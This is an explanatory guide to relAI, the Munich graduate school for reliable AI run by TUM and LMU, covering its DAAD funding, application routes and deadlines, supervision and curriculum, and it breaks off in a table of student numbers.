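# How relAI, the Munich graduate school for reliable AI, recruits and trains its master's and doctoral students

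## What relAI is and what a place in it means

The Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, or relAI, is a graduate school in Munich for master's students and doctoral researchers who work on making artificial intelligence dependable. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) run it together. The German federal research ministry has funded it since July 2022 through the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), which supports three AI graduate schools of this type. Students earn an ordinary master's degree or doctorate from TUM or LMU, not from relAI, which adds funding, supervision, further training and its own certificate.

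The founders justified the school by arguing that people will not accept AI in hospitals or on the roads unless they have reason to rely on it. LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022) asks how anyone can ensure that a self-learning algorithm reaches correct decisions because it has learned the right thing. For example, a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays may be recognising the scanner of the hospital that treated most of the sick patients, in which case it will fail at other hospitals. relAI aims to train people who can find such faults and understand what they mean for the public.

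### The university's degree and the school's place

Master's students at relAI take their degree at TUM or LMU, which teaches the course, examines them and confers the degree. According to DAAD's profile of the school, *Zuse School relAI*, a bachelor's graduate can apply for a relAI scholarship only if one of these universities has accepted them onto a master's course in computer science, mathematics or a related subject. The profile also refers to relAI's "master's and PhD programme", which can mislead because it sounds like a degree course. TUM (2023) described relAI as an individual programme that complements the existing teaching. A master's applicant whom relAI turns down therefore keeps the university place and can take the same degree without the school.

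Funding depends on the type of place. An MSc scholarship holder receives a monthly stipend, while a funded PhD candidate is a salaried employee. An associated PhD candidate is funded from elsewhere, usually by a supervisor's research grant, but follows the same curriculum and can receive relAI's travel grants. One person can hold two of these places in turn, since the DAAD wanted its schools to support students from the start of the master's to the end of the doctorate. *Deep tech needs deep thinking* (Lüber, 2026) profiles Nil Ayday, who came to relAI from Turkey as a master's student and stayed for a doctorate.

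### Who is a fellow

relAI uses "fellow" for supervisors, never for students, though outsiders often call a funded student place there a fellowship. The terms to search for when looking for funding are "master's scholarship" and "PhD position".

This use of "fellow" is older than relAI. In *Information for fellows from science and industry* (2021), the DAAD defined the fellows of all its AI schools as established academics and researchers from companies. They devise the curriculum, advise on master's theses and dissertations, offer internships and look out for exceptional students. relAI's profile on the DAAD website lists 33 academic fellows, without a date. TUM used the same terms in *relAI Symposium 2025*, its report on the school's annual meeting, calling the professors Julia Schnabel, Stefan Feuerriegel and Claudia Eckert relAI Fellows and the people who presented posters relAI students.

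The word "associated" is also confusing because it applies to both students (associated PhD candidates) and another kind of supervisor (associated fellows). The DAAD originally intended the title of associated fellow for well-qualified colleagues from abroad. relAI has used it more freely; for example, Tobias Lasser, who works at TUM, became an associated fellow in April 2024, as his research group announced in *Tobias Lasser is now an associated fellow of relAI* (2024).

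### How the DAAD chose and funded the schools

relAI owes its existence to a national competition. In June 2021 the DAAD published a call for applications, DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence 2022-2027* (2021), for what it expected to be three schools. They bear the name of Konrad Zuse, the engineer behind the first freely programmable calculating machine. The call grew out of the federal government's AI strategy, and its purpose was as much recruitment as teaching: Germany wanted to attract AI researchers from abroad and keep them. For that reason the DAAD stipulated that people from abroad should make up at least half of those who receive scholarships and jobs.

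The competition had two rounds. Universities first submitted an outline, by 22 October 2021, and the DAAD planned to invite between five and seven of them to write a full proposal by 15 March 2022. Its selection committee was to consist of academics, researchers from bodies such as the Max Planck Society, and representatives of the Stifterverband, who spoke for business. They judged each proposal on

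- its fit with the aims of the programme,
- the quality of the school's concept, including the standing of its fellows,
- whether teaching and supervision across several sites would work in practice,
- and its plan for securing the results and sustaining the school.

Eighteen consortia submitted expressions of interest, six went on to full proposals and three won, according to Kooperation international's *More international AI specialists for Germany*. The DAAD announced the result on 18 May 2022 (*Konrad Zuse Schools*, 2022). TUM leads relAI, with LMU, two Fraunhofer institutes and the research centre Helmholtz Munich as founding partners. The other two winners are ELIZA, a school for learning and intelligent systems led by the Technical University of Darmstadt, and SECAI, led by the Technical University of Dresden, which works on combining different AI methods and building them into electronics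 and devices. TUM also belongs to ELIZA.

The ministry promised €24 million for all three schools together, and up to €3 million a year for each "in the medium term". In the call, the DAAD capped each school's grant at €600,000 for 2022, €1.7 million for 2023, €2.5 million for 2024 and €3 million a year from 2025 to 2027. A school can spend the grant on staff, scholarships, doctoral salaries, travel and events, but not on basic infrastructure or mainframe time. The DAAD expects the universities to provide offices and laboratories.

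relAI's share of this money is harder to establish. LMU put it at €13.8 million up to 2027, which is exactly the sum of the yearly caps and so suggests a maximum. TU Dresden's *School of Embedded Composite Artificial Intelligence startet zum 1. Juli* (2022) gives a similar figure for SECAI, €13.2 million, and the two sums together exceed the €24 million that was meant to cover three schools. In December 2025 the federal government told parliament that the whole programme would receive about €25 million from 2021 to 2027, in an answer printed as the Bundestag's *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (2025). An equal split would give each school a little over €8 million. €13.8 million is therefore probably the most relAI could receive under the call, and its actual income may well be lower.

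### Start, directors and office

Funding for relAI began in July 2022, and the first master's and doctoral students were due to start that October. The Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, formally opened the school on 26 July 2023, when it already had students. This is why some accounts date relAI to 2022 and others to 2023.

The founding directors are Stephan Günnemann, professor of data analytics and machine learning at TUM, and Gitta Kutyniok, who holds the chair for mathematical foundations of artificial intelligence at LMU. They work alongside a steering committee. LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022) listed the committee's other members as Frauke Kreuter and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU and Sandra Hirche and Daniel Rückert of TUM, which gave each university three seats, counting the directors.

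It is less certain whether the same two people direct the school today. Both were directors when it opened in 2023. The DAAD's profile names Günnemann as the school's spokesperson, but that comes from an interview in the school's first months. Applicants who need the current director's name can ask the coordination office.

That office belongs to the Munich Data Science Institute, a TUM research institute whose executive director was Günnemann when relAI opened. The institute's staff helped set up the school before it had its own team. LMU shares control of the school and has a relAI address in central Munich, while the institute is in Garching, north of the city.

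relAI also has partners outside the two universities, including AI centres at Stanford, Princeton and New York University, and companies such as Siemens, BMW, Google and Munich Re. For students, these are mainly places to do a research stay or an internship.

### When the present funding ends

Under the call, DAAD funding for the Zuse Schools ends on 31 December 2027 at the latest. The government's answer of December 2025 also gives 2027 as the final year and mentions no extension. This omission proves little, because elsewhere in the document the government declines on principle to discuss decisions it is still preparing. Lüber's article of May 2026 describes all three schools as up and running but does not cover what comes next. There is thus no sign of a decision for or against renewal. The DAAD intended from the start to evaluate whether the model could last, and it required every applicant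 to submit a plan for sustaining its school.

DAAD's *Context and programme objectives* says that the DAAD funds master's students for up to two years and doctoral candidates for three, so new students could still be in the programme when the grant ends in December 2027. A two-year scholarship that began in October 2026 would run until autumn 2028, about nine months past the end of the grant, and a three-year doctoral contract signed now would run about two years past it. The universities may have planned for this, but anyone with an offer should ask who pays from January 2028 before accepting it.

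### Safety, security, privacy and responsibility

relAI divides reliability into four aspects, and the DAAD's profile gives a short definition of each. TUM as a whole, of which relAI is a small part, supplies recent illustrations of the first two.

**Safety** concerns how to design AI tools so that they cause no harm or danger. TUM gives the example of robots that must not endanger life. In November 2026, TUM researchers presented an AI model that teaches robots to recognize their limits (*“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations*, TUM, 2026). A robot that can tell when a task is beyond it has a chance to stop before it hurts someone.

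**Security** concerns resilience against attacks and information leaks. TUM's *Protecting autonomous vehicles against cyberattacks* (2026) describes research into how attacks on cameras and sensors can deceive a self-driving car, with the aim of developing defences. If a car misreads a road sign because the sign is dirty, that is a safety problem, but if an attacker has altered the sign, it is a security problem.

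**Privacy** covers the protection and confidentiality of data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and shares the model with other clinics. If a user can work out from the model's answers whether a particular person was one of those patients, confidential medical information has leaked, even though nobody broke into the hospital's computers. Privacy overlaps with security, since the DAAD's definition of security also includes leaks.

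**Responsibility** means building social norms and ethical principles into AI systems. A tutoring program might explain mathematics correctly and keep its data safe but still give worse feedback to pupils who write in a second language. The other three definitions don't clearly rule this out. Someone has to decide what counts as fair treatment and find a way to measure it.

relAI uses the word "safety" more broadly than the field known as AI safety, where it often refers to the danger that very capable systems escape human control. The definition in relAI's public descriptions is broad enough to include loss of control but doesn't single it out, and the examples come from medicine, robots and vehicles. A student interested in loss of control would need to find a fellow who shares that interest.

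### The research areas

The four aspects span five research areas. The first, mathematical and algorithmic foundations, supplies the methods for the other four. Researchers in this area study what they can prove about a learning algorithm, and under which assumptions. Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, Ayday's doctoral supervisor, works on the theory of machine learning, according to the DAAD's multimedia portrait of the schools, *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*.

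The other four are fields of application. Medicine and healthcare includes medical image analysis, which Schnabel spoke about at the 2025 symposium. Robotics and interacting systems covers machines that act in the physical world, often close to people. Algorithmic decision-making, Feuerriegel's subject at the same event, covers software that makes or prepares decisions.

relAI added its newest field of application, learning and instruction, in 2025, with Jochen Kuhn of LMU and Enkelejda Kasneci of TUM as joint leaders. According to AI-HUB@LMU's *Latest Updates* (2025), a newsletter from LMU's AI network, the field covers intelligent tutoring systems, digital learning assistants and adaptive feedback, as well as trust, privacy and fairness in education. Older descriptions of the school leave it out, and the DAAD's profile still lists only three fields of application.

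When the school opened, TUM stressed that every research area deals with all four aspects. Privacy is therefore as much a topic for the roboticists as for the medical researchers. An applicant can describe a project by naming one aspect and one research area, such as the security of medical imaging or responsibility in automated tutoring.

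## Choosing a route and applying

An applicant's options depend mainly on the degree they already have. Someone with a bachelor's degree can compete for a master's scholarship. Someone with a master's degree can compete for a funded PhD position, or seek an associated one if they already have a salary. Both German and international students may apply.

| Place | Money | Length | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
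| MSc scholarship | Stipend of up to €992 a month | Up to two years | Public call, with a June deadline in 2025 and 2026 |
| Funded PhD position | Salary on TV-L E13, a public-sector pay grade for staff with a master's degree | Three years | Public call, with a January deadline in 2023 and 2026 |
| Associated PhD | Salary from another source, plus relAI travel grants | As long as the outside funding lasts | Through a relAI fellow and an internal call |

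### What each route pays

The master's stipend is €992 a month for up to 24 months, or at most €23,808. Some students will get less because relAI pays only for the remainder of the course's standard length, according to a listing on a scholarship site, Ethio Scholarship's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence relAI Scholarship 2027 in Germany (Funded)* (2026). The selection committee can also choose a shorter period, depending on the budget and the student's progress. A student who began a two-year master's in April 2026 and received the stipend from October would have 18 months left, worth up to €17,856.

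The stipend may not cover the cost of living in Munich. The entry for relAI in DAAD's *International Programmes 2026/2027*, a database of courses, lists a room in a shared flat at €400 to €600 a month. That is 40 to 60 per cent of the stipend, and many rooms in the city cost more. The scholarship therefore suits a student who would take the master's at TUM or LMU anyway and has some other money.

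The DAAD advertises the master's and doctoral programmes at the Zuse Schools as free of tuition fees, but TUM began charging tuition to many students from outside the EU in 2024. Master's applicants from outside the EU should ask TUM whether a relAI scholarship exempts them.

relAI also offers international students grants for travel home, according to LMU's announcement of the 2025 call (LMU, 2025). Under the DAAD's 2021 rules, a school can pay for an international scholarship holder's journey to Germany and back, and for one visit home during a scholarship of up to two years. It can also contribute to the costs of an accompanying spouse or children. German scholarship holders do not qualify for these payments, but they can get money for a stay abroad.

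A funded PhD candidate is much better off, with a salary and social benefits. relAI's first PhD call also offered travel grants for conferences and research stays, according to EuroTech Universities (2022), a network of technical universities. The funded route suits someone who has a research idea but no supervisor with money to hire them. Three years of funding may be too short, since many doctorates take longer. The DAAD's database lists an LMU completion grant, but a candidate would do well to ask early how the supervisor's group usually pays for a fourth year.

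The associated route suits a researcher whom a relAI fellow has already hired or wants to hire. According to the DAAD, the candidate needs outside funding, a topic relevant to relAI, and a fellow as one of their supervisors. The DAAD allowed the schools to include as many externally funded people as they fund themselves, so the route was not meant to be rare.

relAI announces calls for associated places internally, so outsiders are unlikely to see them. The practical route is to look for vacancies in the fellows' research groups and ask at the interview whether the post could come with associated status.

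### From a funded master's to a funded doctorate

The DAAD promotes "consecutive" funding, under which a master's scholarship holder who produces excellent work can move into a paid doctoral post. Nil Ayday, whom the DAAD features in its portrait of the schools, made this move, but there is no published figure for how many scholarship holders have done so.

A scholarship does not guarantee a doctoral place. According to the DAAD's database, the relAI doctorate is not a combined master's and PhD programme, and somebody has to judge whether a student has met the condition of "excellent work". It is also unclear whether relAI's own master's students have to compete in the public PhD call or go through a separate procedure. Students can ask the coordination office, ideally well before their final semester.

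Students who do have to compete can apply before finishing their degree, provided their transcripts show that they will finish before they join relAI. A student who expects to finish in September 2027, for example, could apply in January 2027 and begin that autumn, if that round allows late starts as the last one did. Waiting for the degree certificate would mean applying in January 2028 and going at least six months without relAI funding.

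### Requirements and documents

Afroscientric's *PhD Positions in Reliable AI* (2025) reprinted relAI's own text on the requirements, which is the fullest public account of them. Scholarship applicants need an excellent bachelor's degree, and PhD applicants an excellent master's, in computer science, mathematics, engineering, natural sciences or another subject related to data science or AI. Both also need a genuine interest in some aspect of reliable AI within one of the school's research areas. relAI does not define "excellent" by a minimum grade.

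Every applicant submits

- a CV,
- copies of diplomas and transcripts,
- a motivation text of at most 1,500 characters, which should also cover previous experience in the field,
- and proof of English at level C1, the second-highest of the six European levels, or proof that they took a degree taught mainly in English.

PhD applicants also name two relAI fellows they would like as supervisors and explain in up to 1,000 characters why each would be a good fit. They give the names and addresses of two researchers who have agreed to write recommendation letters.

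The motivation text is limited to 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, and the explanation for each supervisor has room for about 160 words. Applicants can use the motivation text better by naming one problem, such as medical models that fail when a hospital changes its scanners, and describing what they have already done that is relevant to it, than by including a life story or praise of Munich.

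The English requirements in the DAAD's database differ slightly from relAI's own. The database lists an official certificate, such as Cambridge's C1 Advanced, as a requirement for PhD applicants and does not include the alternative of an English-taught degree. relAI's own text should take precedence, since relAI makes the selection. Applicants relying on an English-taught degree should ask their university for a letter confirming the language of instruction. The database also lists basic German (level A1), but no proof is required.

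Scholarship sites can help applicants notice that a call has opened, but they are less reliable about its conditions. Ethio Scholarship lists "good physical and mental health" as a requirement, but the text that Afroscientric reprinted does not include it. Ethio Scholarship also advises applicants to request recommendation letters, although relAI asks only PhD applicants for referees.

### A master's application in 2026

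In early May, the scholarship site Opportunities for Youth (2026) listed 15 June as the deadline for relAI's call for master's students starting in autumn 2026, and Ethio Scholarship gave the same date. Neither site is run by relAI, but the date is close to the previous year's deadline of 17 June.

Applicants had to apply separately to a master's course at TUM or LMU, and most of those deadlines fell around the end of May. Someone who discovered relAI in the first week of June and had not yet applied to either university was probably too late for that autumn.

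Applicants can send relAI the scholarship form before hearing from the university, and any offer then depends on admission. The DAAD's profile of relAI seems to require the university's decision first, so a cautious reader could have waited for an admission letter and missed the 15 June deadline.

The relAI deadline was 23:59 "anywhere on Earth", a convention that uses the last time zone to reach midnight. In Munich that was 13:59 on 16 June. The extra hours guard against confusion over time zones, and applicants would be unwise to plan on using them.

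In the 2025 round, for example, relAI planned to start notifying successful applicants in August and to contact people on the waiting list as late as September. Everyone else was to hear in late September, so applicants who had heard nothing in August could still be admitted.

Some applicants learn the result of their relAI application only weeks before teaching begins in October. They have to decide whether to accept a university place, and perhaps rent a room, without knowing whether they will receive the stipend of €992 a month. Those who need a visa may have to show, before relAI has decided, how they will support themselves. An applicant who could not afford the course without the stipend needs a backup source of money.

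Ethio Scholarship described the 2026 call as open to students starting in spring or autumn 2026. A student who had begun in the spring could therefore still apply, but would have fewer months of funding left.

### A PhD application in 2025/26

relAI takes PhD applications through a portal at LMU, where applicants must log in before they can open the form. It published this timetable for the last round:

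| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | Deadline for applications |
| 20 January | Deadline for references |
| January and February | Screening |
| February | Interviews |
| March | Decisions |
| 1 April, or later in 2026 | Start of the position |

The call was open by 10 December 2025, when Afroscientric reposted it. The first PhD call ran at nearly the same time of year. EuroTech Universities announced it on 1 December 2022, with a deadline of 9 January. Both application periods ran over Christmas, when professors are hard to reach.

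Applicants had to submit their part by 13 January, and referees had only one more week to send their letters. relAI does not state publicly what happens to an application if a reference arrives late. The safest course is to ask both referees in November, tell them the likely dates and check with them again in early January.

The timetable does not specify whether interviews take place in person or online. DAAD rules allow the schools to pay for travel and accommodation for selection interviews, so a candidate invited to Munich should ask relAI about this before buying a ticket. Successful candidates had at most a month between the decision and the earliest start date. Few people could get a visa and move to Germany in that time, so the option of a later start is important.

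### Choosing two fellows

PhD applicants can choose from many supervisors. The Munich Data Science Institute's mid-2026 job advert, *Coordinator of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the number of supervising professors as more than 50. The DAAD's profile gives a lower figure, so applicants should use the school's current list.

An applicant who wants to study how to protect patients' data when hospitals train a shared model on their scans might sensibly choose one fellow who works on privacy in machine learning and another who works on medical imaging. A famous roboticist would be a poor choice, because the applicant would struggle to fill even 1,000 characters with reasons. relAI invites applicants to illustrate the fit with a thesis topic, and it is hard to propose a specific topic that builds on a fellow's recent papers without understanding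 them.

Naming a professor who is not a relAI fellow probably wastes one of the two choices. It is unclear whether associated fellows count, because relAI's text refers only to "relAI Fellows", so anyone hoping to work with one should ask first. The host fellow also determines whether a doctoral student enrols at TUM or LMU.

The call does not require applicants to get a fellow's agreement before applying. A short email may still be worthwhile, if only to find out whether the fellow expects to take on anyone that year.

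### How selective relAI is

relAI has not published applicant numbers, so no acceptance rate is available for any of the routes. It has not published a scoring scheme either, and its only stated criteria are an excellent degree and a genuine interest in the subject. When the school opened in 2023, TUM said it would have places for 15 master's students and 10 doctoral candidates each year.

Judging by the required documents, relAI chooses master's students on their grades, CV and about 250 words of motivation, since they send no references and name no supervisor. For PhD applicants, it also has two reference letters, the explanations of fit and an interview. An applicant with slightly weaker grades but a clear project and a referee who knows their research may therefore have a better chance at the doctoral stage.

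Nationality could also matter, because the DAAD's 50 per cent target for people from abroad applies to scholarships and jobs both separately and together. It is not known whether relAI adjusts its choices in a particular round to meet the target.

### The call expected in December 2026

Ethio Scholarship expected the next PhD call to open in December 2026, but as of 5 December there is no public confirmation that it has. If relAI keeps to its earlier calendar, the deadline will fall in the second week of January 2027, which leaves enough time to approach referees and read fellows' papers. Applicants can check the school's application page for the call and join its mailing list to hear about new rounds.

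Two other listings could mislead applicants in the meantime. Funded relAI positions had a fixed deadline in the rounds described here, but the DAAD's database lists no deadline for the doctorate and gives its start as "any time", which could suggest that the school accepts applications all year. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) also has a *Call for Fully Funded PhD Positions 2027*, open from 11 November to 7 December 2026. This is a separate scheme that may also be worth applying to, but applying to it does not count as applying to relAI.

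The end of the school's grant affects the coming round most, because the present funding would cover only the first nine months of a contract that began on 1 April 2027. relAI intends to seek more funding. The Munich Data Science Institute advertised for a coordinator whose duties include applying to continue the project after 2027. The coordinator's contract initially ends on 31 December 2027 and can be extended only if the funding continues. A PhD candidate therefore has good reason to ask for a contract that covers the full three years.

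## Supervision and required training

A master's student at relAI has one fellow as a personal supervisor, while a doctoral candidate has a team of supervisors. Both follow a relAI curriculum that combines work TUM or LMU would require for their degree anyway, such as the thesis, with extra work.

### Supervision during the master's

Each relAI master's student works one-to-one with a fellow and also has a doctoral candidate as a mentor, according to the DAAD's profile of the school. At a large university, a master's student can otherwise go several semesters without discussing research with a professor. The DAAD does not specify how often students meet their two mentors or how the mentors divide the work. The doctoral candidate is probably more helpful when an experiment fails, and the fellow when choosing courses and a thesis topic.

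Students can choose to write their master's thesis with one of relAI's industry partners. A company may have data and practical problems that a university group lacks. It may also want to keep some of the results confidential, so a student who hopes to publish should settle this with the company and the fellow before starting.

Mohamed Amine Ketata, a TUM student in the first cohort, joined relAI to gain research experience during the master's thesis. In the Munich Data Science Institute's report for 2021–2023, Ketata says he has become better at research, communication and presenting since joining. The institute hosts relAI's office and chose which students to quote, so this account shows what the school can offer a keen student but not what students typically experience.

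### Supervision during the doctorate

Each doctoral candidate has a team of relAI fellows and external partners who advise on the technical side of the thesis and on personal development. Stephan Günnemann, a founding director, told the DAAD that experts from both method-based and application-oriented research supervise the school's doctoral students.

In the project on protecting patients' data in a model shared by several hospitals, a supervisor who works on methods can check the mathematical argument that the model reveals almost nothing about any one patient. A supervisor from medical imaging can judge whether the protected model still finds the tumours that matter to a radiologist. Stronger privacy protection often makes a model less accurate, so the candidate needs advice from both supervisors to decide how much accuracy to give up.

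The Munich Data Science Institute reports that industry partners take part in supervision, and the DAAD says that all the Zuse Schools have mentors from companies' research departments, but neither gives the number of doctoral candidates who have such a mentor. Candidates who want one can ask the host fellow which companies the group already works with.

Doctoral candidates can themselves mentor master's students. This takes time, but it is useful practice for anyone who hopes to lead a research group.

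Candidates enrol at the host fellow's university and take the doctorate under its rules. An applicant who strongly prefers TUM or LMU therefore has good reason to focus mainly on fellows at that university.

### Whether both universities must supervise

Doctoral students can have supervisors from both universities, but no published rule requires it. Applicants for a funded PhD position name two fellows, and the call, as reprinted by Afroscientric, does not require one from each university. An associated PhD candidate needs only one fellow among the supervisors. A master's student has only one fellow.

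In its 2021 call, the DAAD wanted fellows to form teams across several locations, and it judged each proposed school partly on its plan for matching students with supervisors. These conditions applied to the school as a whole and did not require every candidate to have a supervisor at each site. The idea that both universities must be involved in supervising each candidate probably comes from the term "cross-site supervision", which the DAAD uses for relAI.

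The degree doesn't require it either. DAAD's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, the school's entry in a course database, states that the doctorate is not a joint or double degree. A candidate could therefore have two supervisors at TUM, one for methods and one for medicine, and still have the mix Günnemann described. relAI may have stricter internal rules, so a candidate should confirm the team's make-up with the host fellow.

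### Fellows and partners

The DAAD's figure of 33 academic fellows is probably out of date, because the Munich Data Science Institute counted more than 50 supervising professors in mid-2026. They were supervising more than 100 master's students and doctoral researchers, or about two per professor, although popular fellows may have many more.

relAI is still adding fellows. AI-HUB@LMU's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026) announced two from LMU: Björn Eskofier, who works on AI support for decisions about therapy, and Valentin Hofmann, who works on robust and fair language models. Both are to contribute to teaching and community activities as well as mentoring.

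When LMU announced the school in 2022, it reported more than 20 partners from research and industry. The DAAD's profile now lists 31, 14 of them academic. Twelve of the academic partners are outside Germany, eight of them in the United States, including centres at Johns Hopkins, Duke and Georgia Tech. The other four are the Alan Turing Institute in London, EPFL in Switzerland, the University of Vienna and a centre in Hong Kong.

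The 17 industry partners include carmakers, insurers, the chip manufacturer Infineon and the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers. Three others are institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation, and one is UnternehmerTUM, a centre for start-ups. A partnership does not guarantee a vacancy, so students still need someone at the company or university who wants to work with them. A fellow who already knows that person can help.

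### The four parts of the curriculum

The DAAD divides the curriculum into the same four parts for master's students and doctoral candidates.

| Part | Master's students | Doctoral candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures and seminars | Included | "Optional", but the certificate requires course credits |
| Industry internships and stays abroad | Included; unclear whether every student must do one | Included; unclear whether every candidate must do one |
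| Soft skills and science communication | Included | Included |
| Thesis | Compulsory for the degree | Compulsory for the degree |

The DAAD does not give the number of credits for any part. It refers doctoral candidates to the curriculum page on relAI's website for the full list of compulsory and elective components. EuroTech Universities described the doctoral training as flexible and personalised, so two candidates may have quite different programmes. Candidates can complete all the requirements in English.

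#### Lectures and seminars

Master's students must already take lectures and seminars for their degree. Opportunities for Youth's *Konrad Zuse School relAI MSc Program 2026 in Germany* (2026) also lists scientific and technical coursework as part of the relAI programme. It is unclear whether relAI adds its own courses or mainly asks students to choose suitable ones from the universities' catalogues.

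The DAAD gives conflicting accounts of whether doctoral candidates must take courses. Its profile of relAI calls lectures and seminars "optional for doctoral candidates", but its course database states that they need credits in subject-related courses, "relevant expertise" and participation in relAI activities to earn the relAI certificate.

Both could be true. A candidate might be free to skip lectures and still receive the doctorate, which the university awards, but not the certificate. Or lectures might be only one way to earn the credits, and a summer school or an intensive workshop might also count.

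The profile may also be older than the database entry, which is from the 2026/27 edition. It includes an interview from the school's first months, when Günnemann was still "fine-tuning the curriculum". Doctoral candidates who want the certificate should therefore assume that they need course credits, and ask the coordination office how many. They should also ask whether their contract or associated status requires them to earn the certificate, since this is unclear from both accounts.

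#### Internships and stays abroad

The Munich Data Science Institute describes relAI's training as having three pillars: personalised study, early exposure to real-life problems and an international outlook. Internships are meant to provide the early exposure, and research stays the international outlook.

Students probably don't all have to do both an internship and a stay abroad. The DAAD's profile includes both in the curriculum without calling them optional. In the interview on the same page, however, Günnemann says participants get "the opportunity" to do research stays, and the DAAD's 2021 call describes time abroad as possible. A student who cannot leave Munich could ask whether an internship or a project at a local partner would be enough.

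The DAAD's rules allow a school to fund stays abroad and to pay for travel and accommodation when its scholarship holders attend internships, workshops or conferences. The DAAD's database also lists an LMU travel grant for doctoral candidates.

Juan Carlos Perdomo, an assistant professor at New York University, told the DAAD about a collaboration with a visiting relAI researcher that produced a joint paper. Such stays are most likely to be productive if the visitor arrives with a specific problem that the host also wants to solve.

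relAI also brings researchers to Munich. According to Günnemann, international fellows can come as visiting scholars to do research or give a series of lectures, so students who stay in the city can still meet people from the partner universities.

#### Soft skills and science communication

The DAAD lists courses in soft skills and science communication for both master's and doctoral students but does not name them. Such courses typically cover presenting, writing for non-specialists or managing a project. They are particularly useful at relAI because people who work on reliable AI may have to explain to a doctor or a regulator why a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is still unsafe.

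Students can also practise at the school's events, such as the symposium in November 2025, where they presented posters. It is unclear whether presenting a poster counts towards this part of the curriculum.

#### The thesis

The thesis overlaps with the degree more than any other part of the curriculum does. Students do not have to write a second one for relAI, but their topic should concern some aspect of reliable AI.

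#### relAI activities

Doctoral candidates also have to take part in relAI activities to earn the certificate. The DAAD does not define these, but the Munich Data Science Institute's advertisement for a coordinator suggests they include career fairs, seminars, symposia, workshops, seasonal schools and retreats. The Zuse Schools also hold a joint network meeting each year.

LMU's *Joint Session with relAI* (2026) describes a smaller event in June 2026, where Emil Partow, a doctoral student in mathematics at LMU, showed how AI agents can become "research companions". The participants then discussed how researchers' work will change and how to protect scientific integrity. A session like this takes little of a candidate's time compared with a retreat or seasonal school, which can last several days.

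### A possible master's plan

A hypothetical student began a two-year master's in computer science at LMU in October 2026 with a relAI scholarship and wants to study AI systems that rank patients by how urgently they need treatment. In this example plan, "probably" and "perhaps" mark inferences, and the order of the steps is only an illustration.

| Time | Step | Counts towards the degree | Counts towards relAI's training |
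|---|---|---|---|
| First semester | Basic courses in machine learning | Yes | Probably |
| First semester | Meetings with the fellow and the doctoral mentor | No | Yes |
| Second semester | A lecture on preference learning and a seminar on recent machine learning research | Yes, if the degree rules list them | Probably |
| Summer break | Eight-week internship at a medical technology company | Only if the degree gives credit for internships | Probably |
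| Third semester | Remaining courses for the degree | Yes | Perhaps, depending on the subject |
| Third semester | Course in science communication | Perhaps, as an elective | Probably |
| Fourth semester | Thesis on fair ranking, supervised by the fellow | Yes | Yes |

LMU's *Courses offered at the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists both of the second-semester courses used as examples here, "Preference Learning and Ranking" as a master's lecture and "Recent Advances in Machine Learning" as a master's seminar. Preference learning trains a model on comparisons, such as a doctor's judgement that one patient should go before another. Eyke Hüllermeier, a member of relAI's founding steering committee, teaches both courses with colleagues, so relAI would probably accept them, but LMU's list does not mention the school.

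The extra work in this plan is mainly the internship, the communication course and any relAI events. If the degree gives no credit for internships, the student gives up most of a summer break. Writing the thesis with the same company could save time because the student would already know its data.

A TUM student may be able to get similar experience within the degree. In the TUM-DI-LAB, which the Munich Data Science Institute describes in the same report, teams of master's students work on projects for outside sponsors. In one project, students developed a forecasting model for Amazon's supply chain, supervised by two people from the company and a TUM doctoral researcher. In another, sponsored by MIT and a TUM chair, students worked on predicting how proteins bind to each other. M. A. Ketata, evidently the relAI student whom the institute quotes, is first author of the resulting paper. relAI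 might count such a project as industrial or international experience, but a student should confirm this first.

The DAAD's database lists the certificate requirements only for doctoral candidates, so master's students should ask in their first semester whether they can also earn a certificate and what it requires.

### A possible doctoral plan

For example, a candidate who won a funded position in relAI's last round and started on 1 April 2026 would have a three-year contract ending on 31 March 2029, after six semesters. The candidate in this example is working on the shared hospital model described earlier. The host fellow is a TUM professor who specialises in privacy, so the candidate is enrolled at TUM. A second fellow works on medical imaging.

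| Time | Step | Counts towards the doctorate | Counts towards the relAI certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Agree on the topic and the supervision team | Yes | Not by itself |
| First year | Specialised course on privacy in machine learning | Depends on TUM's doctoral rules | Yes, if relAI accepts it as subject-related |
| Second year | Three-month research stay at Johns Hopkins | Yes, if the results go into the dissertation | Probably, as "relevant expertise" |
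| Second year | Mentor a master's student | Probably not | Perhaps, as a relAI activity |
| Second year | Course in science communication | Depends on TUM's doctoral rules | Probably |
| Every year | relAI symposium and one other event | Probably not | Yes, though the required number is unclear |
| Third year | Finish and submit the dissertation | Yes | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the DAAD includes the thesis in the curriculum but does not mention it among the requirements for the certificate. relAI might award the certificate once a candidate completes the training, or only after the university accepts the dissertation. The difference matters to anyone who needs more than three years and wants to show the certificate to an employer before finishing.

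The three-month research stay at Johns Hopkins takes the most time in this plan, but it need not delay the doctorate if the candidate spends it on a dissertation chapter. The privacy course can also help with the dissertation if the candidate takes it in the first year, before settling on a method. A course taken in the third year only to make up missing credits would take time away from writing.

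Candidates who were relAI master's students should ask whether their earlier courses count again. If they don't, someone who has already taken most of the relevant lectures at TUM may have to look for courses at LMU or a summer school.

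## Who the students are and what the cohorts have produced

relAI grew from 28 students in July 2023 to more than 100 by mid-2026. Public counts rarely separate master's students from doctoral candidates, and none of them separates funded PhD candidates from associated ones.

### Student numbers since 2022

At the opening in July 2023, founding director Gitta Kutyniok told TUM that the school had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates. About 50 students came to relAI's second Welcome Day that October, according to *We must be able to trust artificial intelligence*, the DAAD's profile of Nil Ayday. The total of more than 100 comes from the Munich Data Science Institute's advert for a relAI coordinator.

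| Date | MSc scholarship holders | Funded PhD candidates | Associated PhD candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 8 | 20, including any associated candidates | Included in the 20 | 28 |
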